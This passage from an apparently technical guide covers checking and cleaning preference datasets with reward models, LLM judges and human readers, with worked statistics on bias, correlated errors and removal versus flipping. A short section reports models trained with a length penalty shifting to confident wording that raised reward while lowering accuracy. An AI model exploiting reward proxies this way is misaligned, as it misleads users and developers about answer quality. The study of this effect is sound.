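Shinoda and colleagues designed CIRM to avoid this trade-off. It finds the neurons in the reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with five features, such as length and bold text, and fixes the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at a typical value. CIRM barely changed FsfairX's accuracy, which rose from 77.9% to 78.0% when the preferred response was shorter and from 95.1% to 95.3% when it was longer. Language models trained on DPO data labeled by the corrected reward models did improve on AlpacaEval 2.0 in most comparisons, which suggests that small changes in the scores can matter when choosing among several responses. For checking an existing dataset with FsfairX,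 the crude length penalty looks more useful.

BiasReducer, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, edits the last layer of the reward model. This layer computes the score as $w\cdot v+\text{constant}$, where $v$ is the model's internal state at the end of the response and $w$ is a list of weights. For a feature such as length, the method estimates the direction $C$ in which $v$ tends to move as the feature increases, and replaces $w$ with

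$$w'=w-\lambda\,\frac{w\cdot C}{C\cdot C}\,C,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. At $\lambda=1$, the scores no longer correlate with the method's internal measure of the feature on the data used to estimate $C$.

Such an edit can also remove information about quality. Suppose $v$ had only two coordinates, quality and length, with weights $w=(1,\,0.5)$. If good answers in the data tend to be long, $C$ might be $(0.6,\,0.8)$. At $\lambda=1$, the edit gives $w'=(0.4,\,-0.3)$. Quality keeps less than half its weight, and the longer of two equally good answers now scores lower. To limit such damage, BiasReducer chooses $\lambda$ so that accuracy on a separate set of labeled pairs falls by at most 2 percentage points.

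The method covers seven features and uses the responses and scores in the new dataset, but not the labels, to determine which to correct. Averaged over five reward models, it raised accuracy from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench pairs in which the better response was plainer. On the 1,000 pairs in which voters had picked the shorter response, accuracy rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still no better than guessing. Both tests contain only pairs in which style favors the worse response, so a correction that reversed the bias would also do well on them. The 2-point limit is the main protection against such a reversal. Setting up the method took about 67,000 labeled pairs plus rewritten responses, a lot of work for a one-off check.

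The method of Fein and colleagues needs only a small set of contrasting examples, such as concise and padded versions of the same answer. It finds the direction that separates them in the reward model's internal state and removes it. Correcting for length this way lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work for sycophancy, because every reduction in agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

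Correcting one bias can also lead training to exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither change occurred without the penalty. The likely reason is that confident wording also raised the reward, so training reinforced it more once longer answers no longer brought a higher reward.

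This shift can't occur while the reward model is only scoring pairs, because a dataset check involves no training. It could occur later, if the developer selects pairs using corrected scores and then trains on them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere. They also surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none reported the evidence needed to make this distinction. A developer who has corrected for length should therefore also compare the model's confidence and sycophancy before and after training.

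### When the reward model has already seen the labels

Overlap between the reward model's training data and the dataset being checked also distorts the check, as already mentioned for FsfairX and UltraFeedback. FsfairX appears to have been trained on HelpSteer too, so the audit by Djuhera and colleagues was partly circular for at least one of its five datasets, and probably for two.

Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the labels in these datasets are right. Disagreement may be more informative than usual, because if FsfairX still ranks a pair the other way after training on its label, the label probably conflicts with what the model learned from many other pairs. Disagreement can reveal isolated mistakes but not systematic ones. If GPT-4 consistently overrated long answers when it scored UltraFeedback, FsfairX will have learned to overrate them too, and the check will not flag those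 pairs. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) report in *From Constitutions to Control* that standard reward models trained on gender-biased preference labels largely reproduced the bias.

When the training data is public, a developer can search it for overlap. For their own experiments, Liu, Miao and colleagues removed every training example that shared a prompt or a run of 13 consecutive words with the test data, about 13% of the total. For a mixture such as TuluDPO, which contains some UltraFeedback pairs, it is worth computing the agreement rate separately for the overlapping pairs.

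A reward model that selected the pairs can't also be used to check them, and a second one helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. In the earlier example, a model writes eight equally good answers, and the first reward model's noise alone decides which are labeled "best" and "worst". If the second reward model's errors have a correlation of 0.6 with the first one's, it will agree with about 92% of the labels, even though every label is arbitrary. At a correlation of 0.3, it will still agree with about 73%. Reward models from the same family usually share training data and may share a base model, so using several of them only partly solves the problem.

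### When the reward model applies a different standard

A reward model can also flag a correctly ordered pair because it was trained to a different standard from the one the dataset is meant to teach. Suppose a dataset is meant to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. In one pair, the chosen response declines to explain how to pick a neighbor's lock, and the rejected one gives clear, accurate instructions. A reward model trained on general helpfulness may correctly score the instructions as more helpful, and the check would then flag the pair even though its order is right for this dataset.

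If 30% of the pairs are like this and all the labels are right, even a perfect judge of helpfulness would agree with only 70% of the labels. Neither a length correction nor a more accurate model of helpfulness would change that. The accuracy $a$ in the formula for estimating the share of correct labels must therefore be measured by the dataset's standard.

A reward model's preferences depend on its training data. When Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two data mixtures, Skywork's helped more with safety and staying on topic, while Tülu's helped more with factual accuracy. Current reward models often do well on safety benchmarks, and the Skywork models mentioned earlier scored 94% to 97% on the safety part of RewardBench 2. But these scores depend on what the benchmark's designers think a model should refuse. A developer building an assistant for security researchers may want it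 to answer questions that should be refused under the benchmark's criteria, and the check would then flag correct pairs.

When the reward model's standard differs from the dataset's, the flagged pairs tend to cluster in categories where the two conflict, such as requests for dangerous information. Unlike flags caused by surface biases, these tend to remain after the developer matches the responses on length and formatting. Reading a few of the pairs usually shows whether mismatched standards are the cause, provided the reader judges the responses by the rule the dataset teaches rather than by personal preference.

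### Tests for a particular dataset

The easiest test is to count how often the chosen response is longer, and how often it has more headings, bullet points or bold text. This doesn't require a reward model. In the example at the start, the chosen response is longer in 70% of the pairs, so a reward model's agreement rate of 75% is much less impressive than it looks. If the chosen response is longer in only about 50% of the pairs, a length bias cannot raise the overall rate much, though it can still cause wrong flags on individual pairs. The developer can also split the agreement rate by length, as in the first table, with one more line of code. The unweighted average of the table's two rows is 65%, roughly what the agreement rate would be if the chosen response were longer in half of the pairs.

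The developer can also compute the agreement rate only for pairs that match on these features, such as pairs with lengths within 10% of each other and the same number of headings and bullet points. This removes most of the direct effect of style, but it can leave too few pairs for a precise estimate. Matched pairs may also be closer in quality than the rest, or come mostly from one type of task, so a lower agreement rate among them doesn't by itself prove that style inflated the overall rate.

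Rewriting a response avoids this problem because it changes only the style. A script can strip the Markdown formatting from both responses and score them again. If many margins change sign, formatting determined which response scored higher in those pairs. For sycophancy, the developer can delete the user's opinion from the prompt and rescore both responses, as long as the question still makes sense.

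Changing a response's length takes a language model, which might also correct a mistake or make the wording smoother. For some features, Liu, Miao and colleagues accounted for this by also making a control rewrite and subtracting its effect. For example, if padding a response raises its score by 0.8, and paraphrasing it at the same length raises its score by 0.3, about 0.5 of the increase is due to padding. Someone should also read a sample of the rewrites to check that the content is the same.

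The most informative test uses pairs whose correct order is known. Malik and colleagues built such pairs for RewardBench 2 in ways a developer can copy. For formatting rules, they used the program checks described earlier. For math, they took the majority final answer across many responses as a first guess at the right one, then verified every example by hand. A developer's pairs should resemble the dataset in topic and length, and the correct response should be the shorter one in about half of them.

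Pairs of equally good answers also help, because they show how much scores vary when quality doesn't. If two correct answers to the same question often differ by 0.5 in score, a margin of 0.5 in the dataset is weak evidence that the rejected response is worse. RewardBench 2 uses this idea in its section on questions with several correct answers, where the gap between correct and incorrect answers should exceed the spread among the correct ones.

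Known-answer pairs can also resolve the ambiguity in the first table, where the reward model agreed with only 40% of the labels when the chosen response was shorter. Suppose it also picks the correct response in only 40% of the known-answer pairs in which that response is shorter. A rate of 40% is then exactly what correct labels would produce, and the length bias explains the whole gap. If it instead picks the correct response in 70% of those pairs, the formula from the previous section gives

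$$q=\frac{0.40+0.70-1}{2\times0.70-1}=0.25,$$

so about three quarters of the labels in that group would be wrong. If its accuracy there is close to 50%, its scores carry almost no information about the order of such pairs, and the developer needs another way to judge them.

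## Adding other judges and a human sample

A developer who has scored a dataset with one reward model can add more reward models, an LLM judge, a program that tests the answers, or people who read a sample. The table compares these for a dataset of 10,000 pairs.

| Check | Work | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reward models trained on the dataset itself | Ten training runs, 200,000 scores | Labels that conflict with those of similar pairs | Mistakes that the recipe makes consistently |
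| Votes from six published reward models | 120,000 scores | Pairs that a single model misjudged | Biases that the models share |
| LLM judge, asked in both orders | 20,000 calls | Violations of a standard written into its instructions, and ties | Errors that look plausible |
| Test or known answer | Writing the program | Wrong results | Anything the program doesn't test |
| Human sample | Reading 200 pairs | The overall error rate, including errors among unflagged pairs | Most individual errors |

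Scoring pairs with reward models takes little compute. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) needed 1.21 hours on an A100 graphics card to run a 9-billion-parameter language model twice on each of 160,800 preference pairs. If reward models of that size run about as fast, six of them could score 10,000 pairs in under half an hour.

### Reward models trained on the dataset itself

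*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for finding wrong labels. The researchers trained their own ten reward models, rather than using published ones, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons. Each model saw the same pairs in a different random order. The researchers then computed the mean and standard deviation of the ten reward margins for each pair.

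The mean was below zero for about 25% of the training pairs, even though all ten models had trained on those labels. It was −5.86 for one such pair, about how to study for a test. A pair about a running routine had a mean of 0.0027, and its two responses asked the user almost the same questions about what they wanted. At the high end, a refusal to give out a singer's home address scored 9.16 higher than a response that gave an address.

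A reward model can contradict labels it was trained on because it uses the same parameters for every pair, so what it learns from one pair also changes its scores on similar ones. The earlier DPO calculation for very similar pairs with 15% wrong labels also applies here, because the two losses have the same form. The better response ends up 1.73 ahead, so the wrongly labeled pairs have a margin of −1.73. To fit the wrong labels as well, the model would have to memorize individual pairs, which usually takes several passes through the data. Averaging over ten models removes some of the randomness from the order of training.

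Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested the method by sorting a separate validation set by mean margin and comparing its labels with GPT-4's. GPT-4 agreed with 16.4% of the labels in the 500 pairs with the lowest means, 54.4% where the mean was near zero, and 95.6% in the 500 pairs with the highest means. They also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, those trained on the next two were close to guessing, and the rest were useful. They therefore called the lowest fifth "incorrect", the next fifth "ambiguous" and the rest normal, with the strongest preferences at the top. These cutoffs apply to HH-RLHF, and another dataset would need its own.

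The standard deviation helps interpret a mean near zero. For the running pair it was 0.22, so the ten models consistently scored the two responses about the same. A mean of zero with a standard deviation of 3 would indicate that the models disagreed strongly about which response was better.

For labels by construction, the method can miss systematic mistakes, just as checking UltraFeedback with FsfairX can. In the earlier "candid" dataset, 70% of the labels on settled questions are wrong, so the ten models would learn the wrong order there and flag the 30% that are right. On disputed questions, they would flag the 5% that are wrong. In total, they would flag 7.5% of the dataset, and 60% of those flags would be right, but they would find only 39% of the wrongly ordered pairs, none of them on settled questions. An off-the-shelf reward model avoids this problem.

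### Votes from published reward models

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data, including a reward-model committee. For the committee, they chose six high-scoring public reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard. Each model votes against a pair if it scores the rejected response higher than the preferred one. Under the majority rule, the committee flags a pair if at least four of the six models vote against it. Under the unanimity rule, all six must.

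How much this improves on one model depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,500 of 10,000 pairs are wrongly ordered, and each model orders 80% of the pairs correctly. In the "independent" rows below, the models' mistakes are unrelated. In the "shared" rows, the same fifth of the pairs is misleading for all six models. Each orders only 20% of those pairs correctly and 95% of the rest, which still averages 80%.

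| Rule | Mistakes | Wrongly ordered pairs flagged | Correctly ordered pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Majority of six | Independent | 1,352 | 144 |
| All six | Independent | 393 | Fewer than 1 |
| Majority of six | Shared | 1,202 | 1,532 |
| All six | Shared | 882 | 446 |

The majority rule is much better than a single model when the models' mistakes are independent, but hardly better when they share mistakes. In the latter case, flags from the unanimity rule are still more often correct than those from the majority rule, but a third of the unanimous flags are wrong.

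Published reward models often share mistakes because they learned from the same public datasets. A vote of six to zero may then repeat one mistake six times. A standard formula converts $k$ votes into an effective number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two voters. Six models with $\rho=0.4$ count as only two.

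Measurements of LLM judges show how large the correlation can be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 classification questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. On preference pairs, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agree. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second raised the effective number of judges by just 0.11. An ensemble like that of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, whose members differ only in training order, may be similarly redundant.

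A developer should therefore count each pair as one observation, however many judges vote on it. In one example from *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52.

Yeh and Li also read 100 pairs on which their committee and a GPT-4o judge disagreed. The two responses usually had similar quality, and sometimes both were harmful. Yeh and Li suggest that such pairs get mixed votes, so the committee is more likely than the single judge to flag them. This doesn't follow for a majority rule, because if each vote is a coin toss, four or more of the six models vote against a pair only 34% of the time, while a single judge does so 50% of the time. A developer who wants to find ties should look for split votes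 directly.

A vote against a pair can also point to a bad prompt. Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, and many had prompts such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Removing the flagged pairs improved the trained models in most tests, but Yeh and Li had no true labels, so they could not measure how many errors the committee missed or how many correct pairs it flagged.

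### LLM judges and reward models

An LLM judge can apply the dataset's own standard if the developer writes it into the judge's instructions. The judge can also declare a tie and explain its verdict. But it costs more per pair, and its verdict may depend on which response comes first.

In 2024, reward models looked clearly better than LLM judges at hard comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes switching from an LLM judge to a reward model for ranking synthetic responses. On Chat-Hard, the part of RewardBench with responses that are hard to tell apart, the reward model's accuracy was 0.87 and the LLM judge's was 0.54. The judge's accuracy was unusually low even then, since other general models in the report scored between 0.60 (Claude 3 Opus) and 0.81 (Gemini 1.5 Pro). The reward model also had 340 billion parameters, far more than most developers would use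 for a dataset check.

The gap between LLM judges and reward models is smaller in more recent results. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on records of AI agents that use tools over several steps. The best LLM judge, Qwen-Plus, averaged 69.96% over seven groups of tasks, and the best reward model, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 69.21%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B averaged 66.46%.

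The averages hide large differences between tasks. The 8B Skywork model scored 75.35% on recovering from tool errors, slightly above the best LLM judge. GPT-5 scored 84.8% on refusing unsafe requests, while the reward models scored between 49% and 59% and other LLM judges scored as low as 41%. That group has only 51 pairs, so GPT-5's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, but its lead over the reward models is much larger. These agent records are also harder to judge than most chat responses, and stronger LLM judges have appeared since. The results support testing both reward models and LLM judges on pairs with a known order rather than preferring one kind in general.

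Long inputs hurt LLM judges more than reward models. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply above 32,000 tokens and that several evaluators did worse than chance. An LLM judge has to read both records at once, whereas a reward model scores each one separately and so has no order bias.

Order bias can badly distort an LLM judge's agreement rate if a script always puts the chosen response first. Suppose a judge picks the first response in 30% of pairs regardless of content, and agrees with 80% of the labels in the rest. Its agreement rate is 86% if the chosen response always comes first and 56% if it always comes second. Asking in both orders and averaging gives 71%. NVIDIA's developers asked in both orders and kept a pair only if the two verdicts matched. In this example, that rule would keep 70% of the pairs, with 80% agreement. The other 30% should count as undecided, since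 the judge's verdicts on them give no information about which response is better.

### Tests and known answers

For some prompts, neither kind of model is necessary. NVIDIA's developers checked answers to math problems against known solutions and used a Python program to verify instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. For code, a developer can run the same tests on both responses. If only the rejected response passes, the pair is in the wrong order by that standard. If both pass or both fail, the tests can't be used to rank them.

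A test covers only what its author thought of, so a program that passes may still be slow or unreadable. A correct final answer may also follow from faulty reasoning. Answer keys contain mistakes too. NVIDIA's developers found that 13 of 30 reference answers in the reasoning, math and coding parts of MT-Bench were wrong. Someone should read a few of the pairs that fail before trusting the automatic check on the others.

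### An audit of the HH-RLHF test split

Song and colleagues used LLM judges to audit the 8,552 test pairs in HH-RLHF. They chose which pairs to examine without using a reward model. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts and measured how showing Qwen3.5-9B one of these, with its label, changed the probability it gave to the original pair's human-preferred response. They flagged the 450 pairs whose average change was most unusual in either direction.

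They then showed Gemini 3.1 Pro each flagged pair alongside the neighbor that had lowered the probability most, and asked whether either label was clearly wrong. In one flagged pair, a user who had been drinking asked about driving home. The human label favored a response that suggested trying to drive as a test over one that offered to call a car.

Gemini returned 448 usable verdicts and found at least one wrong label in 172 of them. Removing duplicates left 191 mislabeled pairs. Not all of these had been flagged, because the wrong label could belong to a flagged pair's neighbor. Gemini judged the flagged pair itself to be mislabeled in 31.5% of cases, or about 141 pairs. When Song and colleagues repeated the procedure with randomly chosen pairs, the rate was 18.4%.

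Both rates depend on Gemini's judgment, and Gemini saw the human labels, so neither is a verified error rate. But if the 18.4% rate held for the whole test split, Gemini would find fault with about 1,570 pairs, and the flagged set would contain only 9% of them. Someone who reads only the flagged pairs can therefore miss most of the errors in a dataset.

To test whether the results depended on Gemini, Song and colleagues gave the same 448 cases to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini found a wrong label in 38.4% of cases, Llama in 35.0% and Claude in 25.2%. Each pair of judges agreed on only 60% to 68% of cases, and all three agreed on 48%. At these rates, two judges with unrelated verdicts would agree on 53% to 57% of cases by chance.

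Differences in strictness can explain only a small part of the judges' disagreement, though Song and colleagues consider them the main cause. If strictness were the only difference, Gemini would have found a wrong label in every case where Claude did, and the two would have agreed on 87% of cases. Instead, the judges largely disagreed about which labels were wrong. Gemini found a mistake in 191 test pairs, at least two judges did in 118, and all three did in 38.

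Other evidence supports some of the verdicts. Three language models, asked which response was better, disagreed with the human label on 35% to 39% of the whole test split and on 73% to 83% of the 191 pairs. However, they also disagreed with 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini accepted. The flagging method already selects pairs whose labels a language model rates as unlikely, and as Song and colleagues acknowledge, language models may share preferences with the judges. Human readers are needed to find out how many of the labels are wrong.

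### How many pairs people should read

Suppose a reward model has flagged 2,500 of 10,000 pairs. A developer draws 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pairs at random, mixes them, randomizes the order of the two responses in each pair, and gives them to a reader without the labels or scores. The reader applies the dataset's written standard and picks the better response or declares a tie. The developer then compares these choices with the labels.

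If the reader finds 48 wrongly ordered pairs among the flagged ones and 3 among the unflagged ones, each rate counts in proportion to the size of its group:

$$0.25\times48\%+0.75\times3\%\approx14.3\%.$$

The 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{0.25^2\,\frac{0.48\times0.52}{100}+0.75^2\,\frac{0.03\times0.97}{100}}\approx3.5\text{ percentage points}.$$

About 1,425 pairs (roughly 1,075 to 1,775) are therefore wrongly ordered. A plain random sample of 200 pairs would have a margin of 4.8 points, and would need about 380 pairs to match the 3.5-point margin. Sampling the two groups separately therefore saves almost half of the reading. A margin of 2 points would require about 310 pairs from each group.

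The audit also supplies the figure that was missing from the earlier formula, the reward model's accuracy on this dataset. The model was right about 48% of the flagged pairs, where the label was wrong, and 97% of the unflagged ones, where the label was right. Its accuracy is therefore $0.25\times48\%+0.75\times97\%\approx85\%$. It flagged about 1,200 of the 1,425 wrongly ordered pairs, or 84%. (Ties complicate both figures, so it is best to report them separately.)

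The unflagged group has a low error rate, but it deserves as much reading as the flagged one because it contains three quarters of the data. If 3 of 100 sampled pairs are errors, the true rate could be from about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 47 to 640 pairs. Even with no errors in the sample, the rate could be as high as about 3%. The formula above is only approximate with such small counts.

Mistakes by the reader matter most in this group too. If 1% of the unflagged pairs are wrongly ordered and the reader misjudges 2% of all pairs, the reader will on average mark about 3 in 100 unflagged pairs as wrong, and about two of those will be false alarms. A second person should therefore read every unflagged pair that the first reader marked as wrong.

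This sample can't include the pairs that a developer read earlier from the ends of the histogram, because their extreme margins make them unrepresentative. A category of particular concern also needs its own sample. In the "candid" dataset, for example, a plain random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 settled questions.

### When the readers disagree

Some disagreement between human readers is normal. Wang, Zheng and colleagues cite agreement rates of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and the crowd workers who labeled its data, and about 73% among OpenAI's labelers. If two readers agree at a similar rate, treating one reader's answers as the truth would make the results seem more precise than they are.

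A simple procedure is to have two people read every pair and a third settle the disagreements. Wang, Hu and colleagues did this for 291 of their pairs, with a senior annotator as the third reader. They measured the agreement between the first two with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two readers agree on 86% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their kappa is 0.72. Wang, Hu and colleagues measured values from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for safety refusals. But they had already discarded ambiguous cases, so readers of an unfiltered dataset would probably agree less.

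The developer can also report how much the result depends on the disputed pairs. Suppose both readers judge 42 flagged pairs and 2 unflagged pairs to be wrongly ordered, and only one reader judges another 12 flagged and 3 unflagged pairs to be wrong. The estimated error rate is then 12% if only the undisputed errors count, and about 17% if the disputed ones count too. Sampling error adds further uncertainty to both estimates.

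More readers and many pairs per reader make it possible to estimate which readers are reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, alternate between two steps until the estimates settle. They estimate the probability that each pair's true label is "first response better", "second response better" or "tie". They then use these probabilities to estimate, for each true label, how often each reader gives each answer.

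Weighting readers by their reliability can overturn a majority. Leaving ties aside, suppose one reader is right 90% of the time and prefers the first response, while two readers who are right 60% of the time prefer the second. If each response was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favor of the first are $\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^2=4$, a probability of 80%. The calculation assumes that readers make independent mistakes, which can fail for people just as it does for models. Two readers and only 200 pairs provide too little data to estimate reliability well, so adding a third reader is the better choice.

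Huang and colleagues drop pairs whose most likely label is a tie and give pairs with split votes less weight in training, down to one half for an even split. In an audit, split votes are more useful for finding where the standard is unclear. If one reader penalizes hedging and another rewards it, adding readers will only show which view is more common. The developer has to decide which behavior to train for, write that down, and have the disputed pairs read again.

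## Removing, flipping or keeping the flagged pairs

A developer can remove the flagged pairs, flip them so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one, generate new rejected responses, or keep the pairs and train with a loss that allows for wrong labels. Few developers can read 25,000 flagged pairs, so most have to treat whole groups the same way, including pairs that were labeled correctly.

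In the earlier dataset of 100,000 pairs, about 86% of the labels are right, and the reward model orders 85% of the pairs correctly. It flags 25,000 pairs, and about 49% of those have wrong labels.

| Treatment of all flagged pairs | Pairs left | Wrongly ordered | Worth in correctly labeled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 100,000 | 14.3% | 51,000 |
| Flip | 100,000 | 15.0% | 49,000 |
| Remove | 75,000 | 2.9% | 66,700 |
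| Regenerate until the check passes | 100,000 | 2.9% | 88,900 |

The last column follows from the earlier calculation for scattered errors, in which $N$ pairs with a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong labels have about the same signal relative to random noise as $N(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ correctly labeled pairs.

Flipping does worst because it makes every label match the reward model's ranking, so the dataset ends up with the reward model's error rate of 15%, however accurate the recipe was. Flipping every flagged pair therefore helps only if the reward model is more accurate than the recipe. Flipping a smaller group can still help if well over half of its labels are wrong, which may be true of the pairs with the most negative margins.

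Regenerating the flagged pairs looks like the best option, and it takes little work when a script made them. At an agreement rate of 75%, each accepted pair takes 1.33 attempts on average, assuming a new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. On the settled questions of the "candid" dataset, however, 70% of new pairs would also come out in the wrong order. The same reward model would accept 36% of all the new pairs, and 29% of the accepted ones would still be wrong. If a prompt fails two or three times, the recipe probably doesn't suit it, and it is better to drop the prompt than to keep sampling until the reward model makes a mistake.

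### Thirteen cleaning methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li compared removal and flipping in their benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They trained Llama3-8B to imitate the chosen responses in a dataset and then applied DPO, once with the original data and once with each cleaned version. A reward model not used for the cleaning scored the trained models' answers to test prompts. The table gives the average scores, which are comparable only within a column.

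| What the method flags | Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep all | 6.001 | 4.109 | 6.318 | 6.509 |
| Pairs that GPT-4o scores in the opposite order | Remove | 6.113 | 4.189 | 6.928 | 5.657 |
| | Flip | 5.766 | 3.991 | 5.745 | 5.300 |
| Lowest average margins from eight models trained on the dataset | Remove | 6.333 | 3.889 | 6.482 | 6.534 |
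| | Flip | 5.248 | 4.114 | 6.125 | 5.207 |
| Pairs that all six published reward models vote against | Remove | 6.278 | 4.050 | 3.273 | 5.211 |
| | Flip | 6.842 | 4.020 | 3.201 | 5.371 |
| Pairs that at least four of the six vote against | Remove | 7.287 | 4.253 | 8.478 | 6.834 |
| | Flip | 7.010 | 4.028 | 3.179 | 5.458 |
| Simpler prompts | Remove | 6.720 | 4.001 | 7.034 | 6.518 |
| Prompts on topics already covered | Remove | 6.770 | 3.905 | 7.174 | 6.682 |
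| Chosen responses that the prompt makes too easy or doesn't help to predict | Remove | 3.972 | 3.843 | 6.244 | 5.826 |
| Smallest difference between the two responses on that measure | Remove | 5.817 | 3.992 | 7.105 | 6.750 |
| | Flip | 5.327 | 4.065 | 5.228 | 5.496 |

Removing the pairs flagged by majority vote gave the highest score on all four datasets. Removing beat flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons. The gap was largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the majority-flagged pairs gave a score of 8.478 and flipping them gave 3.179.

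Yeh and Li explain that flipping a pair helps only when both responses are usable and someone labeled them in the wrong order. If both responses are harmful or the prompt is vague, neither order is useful for training. Many of the flagged prompts in HelpSteer2 were vague, while the pairs that passed tended to have a clear instruction or a specific question. Some flagged pairs were already labeled correctly, so flipping them made the labels wrong.

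Two results in the table suggest that fixing wrong labels explains only part of the improvement from cleaning. The two methods that select prompts by complexity or topic don't use the responses at all. They keep only 6,000 prompts, less than 4% of the HH-RLHF training data, yet they raised the score on HH-RLHF from 6.001 to about 6.7. A higher score after cleaning is therefore weak evidence that the cleaning found wrongly ordered pairs.

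The other odd result is on PKU-SafeRLHF. Removing the pairs that all six reward models flagged nearly halved the score, from 6.318 to 3.273, while removing a larger set that includes all of those pairs raised it to 8.478. Label errors do not easily explain this pattern. Training may be unstable on this dataset. Yeh and Li give one score per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of any difference in the table is due to chance.

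### How much to remove and where removal failed

Two of the methods need a developer to choose how many pairs to remove. Yeh and Li tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and recommend 20% to 30%, but the best share varied by dataset. With margins from the eight models, reward scores were highest after removing 30% of pairs on HH-RLHF, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, each larger cut lowered the score further, from 4.109 with the full dataset to 3.992 at 10% and 3.731 at 40%. Only 6 of the 16 settings beat training on the full dataset.

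Majority removal was more dependable. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of a dataset with one of eight training methods. The exceptions were CPO on HelpSteer2, where the score dropped from 6.920 to 4.305, and KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF. (CPO and KTO are alternatives to DPO.)

Removing the flagged pairs helped less reliably with other base models. All four improved on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but Qwen2.5-7B, phi-2 and Llama3.2-1B did slightly worse on HelpSteer2, and Mistral-7B and phi-2 did slightly worse on UltraFeedback. HelpSteer2 has fewer than 9,000 training pairs, so a developer with a small dataset has more reason to be careful about removing pairs.

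The main weakness of PrefCleanBench is that it uses a committee of reward models to clean the data and another reward model to measure success. The committee removes pairs in which reward models score the rejected response above the preferred one. If all these models give higher scores to long, heavily formatted answers, a model trained on the cleaned data could score higher without being better. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two more reward models, and majority removal again scored highest in most cases. However, one of the two is from the QRM family, as is a member of the committee.

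They also had GPT-4o compare answers from models trained on cleaned and original data, using 200 test prompts per dataset. Majority removal won or tied on 65% to 77% of prompts. Counting ties as successes raises these figures, because two equally good models that tie on a tenth of the prompts would each get 55%. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the model trained on flipped pairs also won or tied on 55% of prompts, although its average reward had halved. Neither the win-or-tie rate nor the average reward shows how many of the removed pairs were wrongly ordered.

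### Removal changes the mix of tasks

Djuhera and colleagues measured success with 14 benchmarks that score answers against fixed keys or program tests, which avoids this circularity. They used the annotations from their audit to assemble a new dataset, UltraMix, from the five they had examined.

The first version kept a pair only if the prompt was at least "good", the question was harder than "very easy", and the reward model scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. It then dropped pairs whose chosen response fell in the bottom quarter of its dataset by raw score (the bottom four fifths for the code dataset) and removed duplicates. The raw-score cutoff is questionable, since scores aren't comparable across prompts and the rule may have removed whole kinds of prompt.

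This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. The Llama model trained on them averaged 54.16, barely above the 53.96 from TuluDPO, but did worse on math, coding and instruction following. Djuhera and colleagues blame the task mix. By one of their counts, the share of information-seeking prompts fell from 48.6% in TuluDPO to 28.5%. Their full breakdown by category shows a smaller drop, from 38.3% to 31.4%.

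They then added 17,000 math and coding pairs, which brought the average to 55.36, and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, for which they accepted prompts of only "average" quality. The final version scored 56.04 and was still 30% smaller than TuluDPO. Restoring the task balance probably helped, but the mix of sources also changed. By their composition figures, the final version has about 17,000 fewer pairs from UltraFeedback and 38,000 more from TuluDPO than the first version. Some of this shift may come from how they credited duplicates.

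Other experiments in the same paper help separate the effect of the reward check from the rest of the recipe.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| TuluDPO after the reward check alone | 54.94 | 60.48 |
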